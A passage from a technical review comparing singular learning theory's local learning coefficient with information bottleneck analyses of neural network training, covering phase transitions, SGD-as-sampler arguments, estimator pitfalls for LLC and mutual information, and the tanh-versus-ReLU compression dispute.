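If the two regions have equal loss, they differ only in the second term, and the region with lower λ gains weight by a factor of n^(λ₂ − λ₁). Suppose the other region starts with a thousandfold advantage from its prior volume, and its λ is higher by 1.5. Since 100^1.5 = 1,000, the more degenerate region overtakes it at n = 100, so in this case more data leads to a simpler solution.

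### What the formula rules out

The theory therefore allows the LLC to rise or fall. The table lists the possible changes in the loss and λ when increasing n moves the posterior from one region to another.

| Loss | λ | Can growing n cause the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Yes |
| Unchanged | Falls | Yes, if the constant terms favour the old region |
| Falls | Falls | Only if the constant terms favour the old region |
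| Rises | Falls | Only at small n, and only if the constant terms favour the old region |
| Rises or unchanged | Rises | No |

The last row describes the only case that the theory rules out whatever the constants are, and nobody would expect to see it often in training anyway. Chen and colleagues say that the constant and lower-order terms are not well understood, so the middle rows are hard to use as tests.

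They derive a stricter rule for a sequence of transitions, assuming the constants do not change. Each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. If the first lowers the loss by 0.10 for one unit of λ and the next would lower it by 0.15 for another unit, the posterior skips the middle region. A plot of loss against λ must therefore get less steep as λ increases. Testing this rule requires accurate values of λ, not just evidence that the LLC rises while the loss falls.

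The local formula also does not directly cover the saddles where small networks slow down during training, producing plateaus. The formula requires each region to have its lowest point in its interior, and a saddle cannot be the lowest point of any region around it.

### How much data the formula needs

The formula describes what happens as n goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that this limit may be irrelevant to realistic networks. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for the formula to be reliable grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

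Vaintrob also objects that a small change in the true function can remove exact degeneracy. Suppose the true slope for the network w²x is −0.0005 instead of 0. The excess loss becomes w⁴ + 0.001w², and for small enough ε the second term dominates, so λ is 1/2. But the posterior behaves as if λ were 1/4 until n is around a million, so the proved exponent does not describe its behavior at realistic sample sizes.

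In this example, an approximate version of the theory still works, because one exponent fits over a long range of n. Vaintrob doubts that this is typical. In trained weight matrices, the strengths of the independent patterns often fall off roughly as a power law, with no gap between those large enough to matter and those small enough to treat as zero. Vaintrob sketches a calculation for a two-layer linear model of such a matrix in which the singular approximation incorrectly predicts even how the free energy grows with n.

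Vaintrob accepts that experiments with LLC estimates have found interesting things, but interprets the estimates as measurements of how the loss responds to noise, which don't require an exact singularity. That seems a fair reading of most work on large networks. Murfet argues that the range over which the formula holds is an empirical question, and that the formula has worked at surprisingly small n in the network studied by Chen and colleagues.

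### From sample size to training steps

The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues is a conjecture that a change in training has a matching transition in the posterior. It does not claim the converse, and it does not relate the training step at which the change happens to the critical value of n.

The local free energies depend on the loss and volume of each region, not on the distances and barriers that can keep SGD from following the posterior. Chen and colleagues regard a drop in loss without a rise in λ as the main way their hypothesis could fail. They compared free energy curves for the changes seen in training and found crossings for most, but two at small n were inconclusive. In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that the step from more samples to more training has no rigorous justification.

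One attempt at a justification treats SGD as a sampler, an argument usually credited to work by Mandt and colleagues in 2017. Each update combines the true gradient with random noise from the choice of batch. Suppose that the learning rate η is small and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ²/b in every direction, where b is the batch size. The weights then wander like a particle in a warm fluid (Langevin dynamics), and in the long run their distribution is proportional to

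exp(−2bL/(ησ²)).

With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL), so SGD would sample from the posterior with an effective sample size of 2b/(ησ²). For b = 100, η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the effective sample size is 20,000. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same idea to describe SGD as sampling at a temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size.

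Even if this argument held, training steps would not be equivalent to examples, because longer training at fixed settings brings SGD closer to a single posterior with a fixed effective n. The effective n rises only if the learning rate falls, the batch size grows or the gradient noise shrinks.

The argument's assumptions fail for neural networks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) point out in *Almost Bayesian* that the 2017 analysis requires the loss to be quadratic at its minima. This is true only of regular minima, so the proof excludes the degenerate ones that singular learning theory studies. The noise in network training is also neither constant nor equal in all directions.

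Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied the effect of realistic noise in linear networks with balanced, aligned weights. The noise along each feature peaks before the network has fully learned that feature and then dies away, because a network that fits every example exactly gets a zero gradient from every batch. If the labels contain no noise, SGD ends at the same value for each feature as gradient descent without any randomness, so it is not sampling a posterior. With noisy labels, the final distribution is approximately the one expected from the sampling argument. In both cases the network still learns the features in order of strength, though more slowly than under plain gradient descent. Noise therefore does not produce the stages in these networks. Corlouer and colleagues also cite earlier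 work in which SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, gets stuck along degenerate directions.

The best theoretical case for a link concerns training after the loss has reached zero. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies a learner that starts on the set of zero-loss parameters and is subject to equal noise in all directions. As the learning rate goes to zero, the noise can no longer push the learner off that set, but it can still move the learner along it.

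The loss w₁⁴w₂² is zero on the two lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. The value of λ is 1/2 on the line w₂ = 0, away from the crossing, and 1/4 on the line w₁ = 0. A learner on the line w₂ = 0 can fluctuate slightly further sideways where w₁ is small, and averaging over those fluctuations gives a steady pull of −2/w₁ towards the crossing, where the pull becomes infinite. The learner reaches the line w₁ = 0 and cannot leave it, so it ends with a lower λ at the same loss. For the earlier network abx with a true slope of zero, both lines have the same λ, and the learner stops at the crossing, where the multiplicity is higher.

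Larsson derives a candidate for this limiting motion for any analytic loss, but does not prove that the learner converges to it or that the motions on successive parts of the set join into one process. Larsson also fixes the dataset and shrinks the learning rate, whereas Watanabe lets the dataset grow. Larsson's result supports a fall in λ at constant loss, but does not explain drops in the loss. It also requires noise that persists at zero loss. Results from Corlouer and colleagues suggest that ordinary SGD lacks this noise when the labels are clean, so the mechanism best fits SGD with noise deliberately added to the updates.

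Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to describe training in Bayesian terms without assuming that the weights diffuse in the ordinary way. In their experiments, the distance the weights travel late in training grows more slowly than the square root of time, as it does for a particle moving through a porous material. Their model predicts that SGD settles locally into a tempered version of the posterior, which gives more probability to the weight settings that SGD can reach easily. The derivation assumes large batches and a constant λ across the region. They note that λ tends to be constant away from phase transitions, so the model covers the periods between sudden changes better than the changes themselves.

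### Does a low λ explain generalisation?

Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner whose model can represent the truth has an expected excess loss on new data of approximately λ/n after n training examples. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500, so its excess loss after 10,000 examples is about 0.05. A singular model of the same size with λ = 50 would have an excess loss of about 0.005. Counting parameters can therefore badly overstate how much data a network needs.

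Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues against the suggestion in some expositions of the theory that this explains why neural networks generalise. To generalise from limited data, a learner must pick functions that suit the real world, which depends on the prior and on how parameters map to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either. Skalse adds that classical theory already guarantees that well-behaved learners generalise in the limit of infinite data.

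Skalse's example is a 15-parameter model of polynomials in which the coefficient of each power of x is a product of parameters, from one parameter for the constant term to five for x⁴. Skalse's claim that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler functions that fit the same data point seems to be wrong. With enough varied inputs to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ whether its true value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both a constant function and x⁴.

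A low learning coefficient λ means that a function is easy to specify within a particular model, and people might not otherwise call that function simple. The one-parameter model f(x) = (1 − w³)x² is an example. At w = 1 it computes the zero function, and the excess loss nearby is proportional to (w − 1)², so λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it computes x², and the excess loss nearby is proportional to w⁶, so λ = 1/6. By this measure, x² is simpler than the zero function.

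Murfet largely accepted this in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He distinguished the question of how models with more parameters than data can generalise at all from that of why neural networks do so on natural data. He thought that the theory comes close to answering the first, apart from doubts about finite n and SGD, but that it replaces the second with the question of why networks trained on natural data have a low λ and a low singular fluctuation, a related quantity. He also agreed that some introductions had misled readers. In the same discussion, the mathematician Patrick Forré objected that λ does depend on the map from parameters to functions. That is true, but the theorems do not show that the map in a neural network gives useful functions a low λ.

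Skalse's alternative explanation is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, and that SGD finds each function roughly in proportion to how many settings produce it. Both sides agreed that singular learning theory may be more useful for studying transitions.

### Compression of weights and compression of inputs

Specifying a point in parameter space to within an error ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so a more degenerate solution, which has a smaller λ, has a shorter description. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) made this precise with the principle of minimum description length, which ranks models by how few bits are needed to transmit the data with their help.

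In their scheme, a sender first transmits a probability distribution from the model and then transmits the data in a code based on it. The model contains a continuum of distributions, too many for each to have its own code word, so sender and receiver agree on a finite grid. Each grid point gets a code of length log[Vol(W)/V(ε)], where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole parameter space, so distributions that occupy more of the space get shorter codes. A finer grid makes the data cheaper to send but the distribution more expensive, and the best spacing is proportional to 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the total then exceeds the length of an ideal code by

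λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The same terms penalise complexity in the free energy formula. With a million examples, the leading term is about 1,000 bits for λ = 50, compared with 10,000 bits for a regular model with 1,000 parameters. The proof assumes that the model contains the true distribution and that the examples are independent.

A less formal argument extends this to quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. If the rounding may raise the loss by at most ε, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. Urdshals and colleagues tested this prediction on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 and compared it with an estimate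 of the LLC. The relationship was linear over a large range of checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98 for the models shown.

This is useful evidence that the estimates track a real property of large models, whose true λ is unknown. It is weaker as a test of the formula, because an increase of 0.5 in the loss is not small and the fits leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so a shared trend accounts for some of the correlation. Notably, the weights of these models become harder to compress as training goes on.

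In the information bottleneck, compression means a fall in I(X;T), the information that a layer's activations carry about the input, whereas a fall in the LLC means that the weights need less precision. Either can happen without the other. If a hidden layer's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights are free to vary, which makes the solution highly degenerate, but the layer may still preserve every detail of the input. The lookup table described earlier compresses each input to at most one bit, but its weights may need a long and precise description to store the training labels. Under restrictive conditions, Achille and Soatto's theorem links compression in the activations to information in the weights, but not to the LLC.

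## Measuring mutual information and the local learning coefficient

To test either theory on a network, researchers estimate I(X;T) or the LLC at many points during training and plot the results. They can calculate these quantities exactly only in a few special cases, and an estimate can rise or fall when the true quantity does not. Much of the dispute over the information bottleneck is about this problem, and a similar problem affects LLC curves.

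### Mutual information that is infinite or constant

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 and a hidden unit computes T = tanh(X). Since tanh is reversible, T determines X exactly. Specifying X to the nearest thousandth takes about 10 bits, and to the nearest millionth about 20. The number of bits grows without limit as the precision increases, so I(X;T) is infinite.

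Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the input has a continuous distribution and the activation function is tanh, a sigmoid or a leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero). The theorem does not cover the plain ReLU, which can destroy information by setting different negative values to zero. I(X;T) is always finite for a layer of units that output only 0 or 1, because the layer has only finitely many possible output patterns.

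Experimenters often avoid the infinity by treating a finite dataset as the complete set of possible inputs. The true value is then finite but usually constant. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, explain that with random initial weights and a reversible activation function, no two inputs produce the same activations, so I(X;T) equals the logarithm of the number of examples. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 4,096 inputs, so I(X;T) is 12 bits for every hidden layer throughout training. I(T;Y) is constant too, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. If the true values were plotted on the information plane, each hidden layer of such a network would stay at a single point. Any path on the plot comes from the estimator, although the estimator may be tracking a real property of the activations.

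### Binning and kernel density

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each tanh unit, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins and replaced each activation with its bin number. The binned layer T′ depends only on X, so I(X;T′) = H(T′), the entropy of the combinations of bin numbers.

Suppose a unit computes tanh(wx) and receives two equally likely inputs, x = 1 and x = 2. At w = 0.5 the activations are 0.46 and 0.76, which fall in different bins, so the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. If training raises w to 3, the activations become 0.995 and 0.99999, which both fall in the top bin, so the estimate drops to zero. The unit has lost no information, because its activations for the two inputs still differ, and with 2,000 bins the estimate would stay at 1 bit.

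*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed this effect in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. As the bins got smaller, the curves flattened towards the constant 12 bits.

Binning may also explain why I(X;T) appears to rise early in training. Networks usually start with small weights, so most activations are near zero and fall into only a few bins, which keeps the estimate low until the weights grow. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) propose this explanation in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. They trained networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1, so no binning was needed. In the examples they show, I(X;T) was highest after the first pass through the data.

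Binning is even harder with the ReLU, because its output has no upper limit. Lorenzen and colleagues report that critics led by Andrew Saxe used 100 bins that extended to the largest activation at any point in training. A few large activations late in training can then make every bin too wide to separate the early ones. Saxe's group saw no compression, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the group did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly.

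The critics then tried two other methods, again without finding the two phases. Kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian around each recorded activation vector and calculates the entropy of the resulting mixture. This amounts to assuming that the layer has noise of that width, but the analyst chooses the width and the noise is not present in the network. If the Gaussians are very narrow, the estimate approaches the logarithm of the number of examples, and if they are wide, different inputs merge. The width therefore matters much as bin size does. The other method infers entropy from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors, so it also depends on their spacing.

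### Making the loss of information real

Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and measurement, so later layers received the noisy values. This makes I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changed the average number of errors, from 50 to 51, but noise of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200.

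In such a network, I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that can be told apart despite the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with one tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. If the inputs are equally likely and the noise is too small to confuse any of them, I(X;T) is 2 bits. If training pulls the first three activations so close together that the noise hides their differences, I(X;T) falls to 0.81 bits.

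They concluded that binned estimates in ordinary networks also measure this clustering. A fall in a binned curve is therefore evidence that a layer is gathering inputs into groups that are tight relative to the bin size, not that it has discarded information.

The noisy-network method has a proven error bound, but the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the layer's width. For one set of curves, keeping the error within a tenth of the plot's height would have required 4 billion samples according to the theorem. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

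Lorenzen and colleagues used rounding instead of noise. They trained networks in which each unit's activation could take only 2^k values, spread evenly between the smallest and largest activations in the layer. This differs from binning because the next layer receives the rounded values, so the network produces the same output for any two inputs whose activations in a layer round to the same pattern. They did not round the gradients used for training.

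Because all 4,096 inputs of the original task are available, this approach gives the exact mutual information for that network. But the result applies to a coarsely rounded network, and the designer still chooses how coarse the rounding is. An ordinary 32-bit network also rounds its values, but so finely that almost no two inputs produce the same activations.

### The sampling limit

For larger datasets such as MNIST, the available images are only a sample of the possible inputs. The standard method counts how often each activation pattern occurs and puts these frequencies into the entropy formula. With N samples, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, which it reaches when every sample has a different pattern.

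Nothnagel and Geiger tested this method on 1,000 samples from artificial layers of 1 to 20 independent binary neurons. If each neuron is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the true entropy in bits equals the number of neurons. The last column below gives the average estimate that probability theory predicts for 1,000 samples.

| Neurons | Possible patterns | True entropy (bits) | Expected estimate (bits) |
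|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 15 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 10.0 |

With 20 neurons, almost every sample has its own pattern, and the estimate is half the true value. If the true value fell from 20 bits to 15, the estimate would fall by only about 0.03 bits. A flat curve near log₂ N is therefore not evidence against compression.

The number of samples needed grows roughly as the square of the number of possible patterns, so each extra binary neuron nearly quadruples it. Nothnagel and Geiger consider about seven binary neurons safe with 800 samples and ten with 10,000. By this standard, the 60,000 samples used in an earlier study of binary networks with 20-unit layers were far too few. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activations, like some that Lorenzen and colleagues studied, has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns and would need around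 10³⁵ samples.

This objection is weaker if the layer uses only a few of its patterns, but nobody knows in advance whether it does. The objection also does not apply when the experimenter has every possible input. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 binary networks and measured only small layers, though a few were still slightly too wide by their own rule.

### Soft entropy in language models

Language models have thousands of units in each layer, so counting patterns is impractical. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used a method called soft entropy to study models with up to 32 billion parameters, including OLMo2, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training.

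The method scales every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then picks 100 random directions as reference points and divides each vector's weight among them, giving more to the closer ones. Averaging over many vectors produces a distribution over the 100 points, and the method calculates its entropy as a fraction of the maximum, log 100. A temperature setting controls how much of the weight goes to the nearest points. Conklin and colleagues adjust the temperature to the number of dimensions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are all nearly perpendicular and would otherwise be hard to distinguish.

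The mutual information I(X;T) is the entropy of all the vectors minus the average entropy among vectors that share the same input label. The input label is the current token (a word or part of a word), sometimes together with the one to three tokens before it, rather than the whole text the model has read. The output label is a similarly short piece of the text that follows. I(X;T) in these plots therefore measures how strongly the directions of the activations depend on a few recent tokens, averaged over all layers. It can fall because the model has replaced information about the current token with information about its wider context, even if the model has not discarded information about the input as a whole.

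Longer labels bring back the sampling problem. A four-token sequence that occurs once supplies only one vector per layer, which makes its estimated entropy too low and the estimated mutual information too high. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for labels of up to three tokens stabilized by 5,000 text samples, but four-token estimates were noisy, and some crossed a theoretical limit.

Conklin and colleagues also use the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) to report how close models come to optimal compression. This ratio compares a model with the general bound that I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T), which is usually looser than the information bottleneck curve. They could not compute the true curve for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens. They present their entropy estimate as useful for comparing models on the same data, not as the true entropy of the activations.

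### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The LLC, by contrast, is finite and well defined at a minimum of the loss. But it describes the limit as the permitted excess loss goes to zero, and any measurement has to use nonzero excess losses.

Lau and colleagues estimate it by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly around a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network:

λ̂ = nb[mean sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint].

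Here n is the number of examples and b is an inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the data restrict the random movement. The samples come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nbLₙ(w)), which is the ordinary posterior when b = 1. With 10,000 examples, b = 1/ln n ≈ 0.109 and a mean excess loss of 0.02, the estimate is 10,000 × 0.109 × 0.02 ≈ 22.

The formula works because the mean excess loss of the samples is λ/(nb) when the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ. For one weight with loss w², the samples have a Gaussian distribution with mean excess loss 1/(2nb), and multiplying by nb gives 1/2. For w⁴, the mean is 1/(4nb), which gives 1/4. Lau and colleagues chose b = 1/ln n because Watanabe had proved that, at this temperature, the average of nLₙ matches the leading terms of the free energy.

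The samples have to stay near the checkpoint w*, so Lau and colleagues add a penalty (κ/2)‖w − w*‖², where κ is the localisation strength. They then generate samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step changes the weights by

−(h/2)[nb∇L(w) + κ(w − w*)] + √h × random noise,

where h is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the penalty pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

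This practical version goes beyond what anyone has proved. Watanabe's theorem restricts sampling to a fixed neighbourhood, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that using the penalty instead gives the same λ. The sampler also lacks a convergence guarantee. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show in *From Global to Local* that standard convergence proofs for SGLD assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and that these assumptions fail for linear networks with two or more layers of weights.

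### Tests against known answers

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models for which mathematicians have calculated the true learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 of them, with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates followed the theoretical values closely. They remained accurate at minima that SGD had found. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) separately tested a small ReLU network with 100 to 100,000 examples. Estimates from SGLD agreed with those from a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at each step and corrects its numerical errors.

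In the linear test, the theoretical formula gives the lowest λ among all the best solutions, but Lau and colleagues measured λ at randomly chosen ones, so the formula gave only a lower bound on the true λ there. Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by constructing solutions whose λ they could calculate exactly. Some were the most degenerate solutions, in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and others were more typical solutions, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

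All five samplers they compared estimated λ correctly on average at some step size, but many SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where SGLD was accurate. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, worked over a wider range of settings and more often ranked networks correctly by λ, though they overestimated λ at typical solutions.

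These results make the estimator credible for linear networks when it is well tuned. They give weaker support for using it on transformers, which may have kinds of degeneracy that linear networks do not. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on attention heads in a small language model, where the true λ is unknown. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, but SGLD did not.

### Where LLC estimates go wrong

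Lau and colleagues regard step size as the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not have time to spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or cause the run to fail. RMSPropSGLD tends to fail obviously, with absurdly large values, whereas SGLD can return plausible but wrong ones.

The localisation strength κ can change the estimate even when the sampler works perfectly. For the loss 0.01w², whose true λ is 1/2, and the values of n and b above, the expected estimate is 10.86/(21.7 + κ). This gives 0.48 at κ = 1, 0.34 at κ = 10 and 0.09 at κ = 100. If training makes the basin steeper, so that the loss becomes 0.1w², the estimate at κ = 100 rises from 0.09 to 0.34, though λ has not changed. Lau and colleagues recommend κ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong, but even in that range a rising LLC curve may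 partly reflect increasing curvature.

If the penalty is weak, the sampler may move into a region with lower loss than the checkpoint. The estimate can then be negative, which is impossible for the true λ. In tests on an image classifier, Lau and colleagues removed the rare runs that gave negative values or diverged. A smaller error of the same kind would leave the estimate positive but too low, and a reader couldn't detect this from the estimate alone.

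Most checkpoints in a training curve are not at a minimum, so the LLC is not strictly defined there. On a slope, the sampler drifts downhill and the estimate falls. If the gradient at the checkpoint has length 0.01, the slope alone lowers the estimate by about 12 at κ = 10 and by about 1.2 at κ = 100, with n and b as before. A larger κ, meaning a stronger penalty, reduces this effect but also makes the estimate less sensitive to flat directions. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained stable estimates throughout training when κ was large enough. Comparing checkpoints requires stable estimates, but an estimate can be stable without equalling the LLC of any nearby minimum.

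### Comparison with Hessian measures

The older way to describe a minimum uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The table compares these measures with λ for four loss functions of two weights.

| Loss | λ | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rank |
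|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01(w₁² + w₂²) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 3/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The Hessian at the minimum is the same for the last two losses, because w₂⁴ has zero curvature there. The usual formula for the volume of a basin divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, so it fails whenever an eigenvalue is zero. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it also changes the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue, but not the network's function. Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters.

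In practice, LLC estimates differ less from measures of curvature than the theory suggests. If the random movement around the checkpoint were Gaussian with a fixed variance, the mean rise in loss would be approximately half that variance times the Hessian trace. The LLC estimator improves on this because the loss determines how far the weights move in each direction, but the example with κ = 100 shows that curvature can still affect the estimate. When Hoogland and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small transformer trained on linear regression problems, LLC estimates showed clear boundaries between stages of training that Hessian statistics did not. The LLC is therefore more useful for finding stages, whether or not its estimated values are accurate.

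### What to check before trusting a curve

How to interpret a mutual information curve depends first on whether the noise or rounding is part of the network or only part of the analysis. If it is only in the analysis, a fall shows clustering at one chosen scale, and it should persist when the analyst changes the bin size or noise width. The values should also stay well below log₂ N. With soft entropy, the label matters as much as the estimator, because information about one token is not information about the whole input. Conklin and colleagues repeated their main measurement with 50 reference points instead of 100 and on three datasets. The values changed but the rise and later fall remained, so neither the number of reference points nor the dataset is likely to have created the pattern.

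For an LLC curve, the sampled loss should level off before averaging begins, because a slow upward drift means the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues also recommend calculating how often a self-correcting sampler would accept the steps, and aiming for 90–95%. If the rate is lower, the step size should be reduced (their written advice has this backwards). Estimates should lie between zero and half the number of parameters, and a paper should report how many failed runs it left out. The settings should be the same at every checkpoint, and the curve should keep its shape when κ and the step size change. If a rise disappears at a different κ, a change in curvature or slope may have caused the rise.

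## Controlled experiments on the fitting and compression phases

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested their account of training on a task small enough that they could list every possible input. Each input is a string of 12 binary digits representing 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so there are 4,096 patterns. The label is 0 or 1 with about equal probability, and rotating the sphere does not change it. The patterns fall into 64 groups, each containing patterns that are rotations of one another, so a layer could discard at least 6 of the 12 bits of input information without making the label harder to predict.

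Their main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, with tanh activations in the hidden layers. They trained 50 copies by SGD, each with its own random starting weights and training sample, and estimated mutual information from binned activations. When they trained on 85% of the patterns, I(T;Y) rose during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). I(X;T) then fell slowly over thousands of epochs. The copies followed similar paths on the information plane and ended near the same points.

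The paths turned at about epoch 350, just as gradient noise began to dominate. This timing is the main experimental evidence for the claim that SGD noise causes the compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the same pattern on a second artificial task. On MNIST they checked the gradients but did not estimate mutual information.

They also compared the trained layers with the information bottleneck optimum. For each layer, they found the value of β at which the layer came closest to satisfying the self-consistent equations. Five layers were close to the optimal curve, and the deeper layers had lower values of β. This comparison used the binned activations, so it depends on the choice of bins as much as the paths do.

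Some of their results already fitted poorly with the idea that compression makes networks generalise. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also reduced I(T;Y), measured over all the patterns, and they likened this to overfitting. In another experiment, the output layer of a network with six hidden layers had all the label information within 400 epochs, so the thousands of epochs of compression that followed could add little there.

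The information bottleneck account combines four claims: that input compression occurs, that it forms a distinct late phase, that SGD noise causes it, and that it produces good generalisation. Any of these could be true even if the ones after it are false.

### The ReLU experiments and the reply

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed the last three claims and the generality of the first. They reran the experiment with the original code and again found both phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a kernel density estimator instead of bins, but they trained each of those networks only once.

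They traced the difference to saturation. As the weights grow, nearly all of a tanh unit's activations end up in the top or bottom bin, which lowers the binned estimate. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading. Results from two other activation functions fitted this explanation. Softsign, which levels off more slowly than tanh, produced less compression, and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, produced none.

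Whether compression appeared also depended on the bins. When Saxe and colleagues spaced them evenly over a unit's total input instead of its output, which puts more bins where tanh is nearly flat, most layers of the same tanh network showed no compression. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, the information estimate dropped only in the smallest layers near the end of training. There, tanh was so close to its limits that the computer rounded different activations to the same number.

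To test the role of SGD noise, they trained some networks using SGD with a single example per step and others using the exact gradient over the whole training set, which has no randomness. The tanh networks compressed under both methods, and the ReLU networks under neither. The switch from small to large gradient noise also appeared in ReLU and linear networks that never compressed, so the match in timing at epoch 350 is weak evidence that the switch causes compression.

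Linear networks gave a cleaner test of generalisation, because for Gaussian inputs the mutual information has an exact formula if one assumes some noise in the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues trained these networks to imitate another linear network whose outputs were noisy. Of the two networks they compared, one generalised well and the other overfitted badly, though neither showed compression. Contrary to the theory, tanh networks trained on 30% of the original patterns kept compressing while they overfitted modestly.

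Saxe and colleagues also gave a simple reason why I(X;T) cannot determine generalisation when the noise exists only in the analysis. In a network that computes w₂w₁x, with input variance 1 and assumed noise variance 1 in the hidden unit, I(X;T) is 0.5 bits if both weights are 1. If w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 10, the network computes the same function and makes the same errors, but I(X;T) is about 0.007 bits.

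Networks can still discard irrelevant information. In another linear experiment, 30 inputs affected the label and 70 were noise. Information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell. Total information about the input, I(X;T), rose during training, so a plot of it would not show this fall. The fall happened while the network was learning from the relevant inputs, so there was no separate compression phase.

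Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied while the conference paper was still under public review. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, the reply was titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". It criticised the estimator and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. A third group, led by Morteza Noshad, later tested the same network with a different estimator and also found both phases.

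The example shows that some ReLU networks compress, at least by those estimators, but not that compression is a general property of training, which was the larger claim. Results from other groups were just as divided. Among the studies listed in Bernhard Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), Lorenzen and colleagues counted six that had observed a compression phase, six that had not, and nine with mixed results. One of the six that had not was by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi, on ensembles of infinitely wide networks.

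### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues used their noisy networks to help explain the conflicting results. When they trained the single tanh unit described earlier, with three of its four inputs in one class, I(X;T) rose as the activations moved apart. It then dropped at about epoch 1,000 and again at about epoch 10,000, as activations from the larger class merged one after another. With more noise, the three activations from that class were indistinguishable from the start, and I(X;T) only rose.

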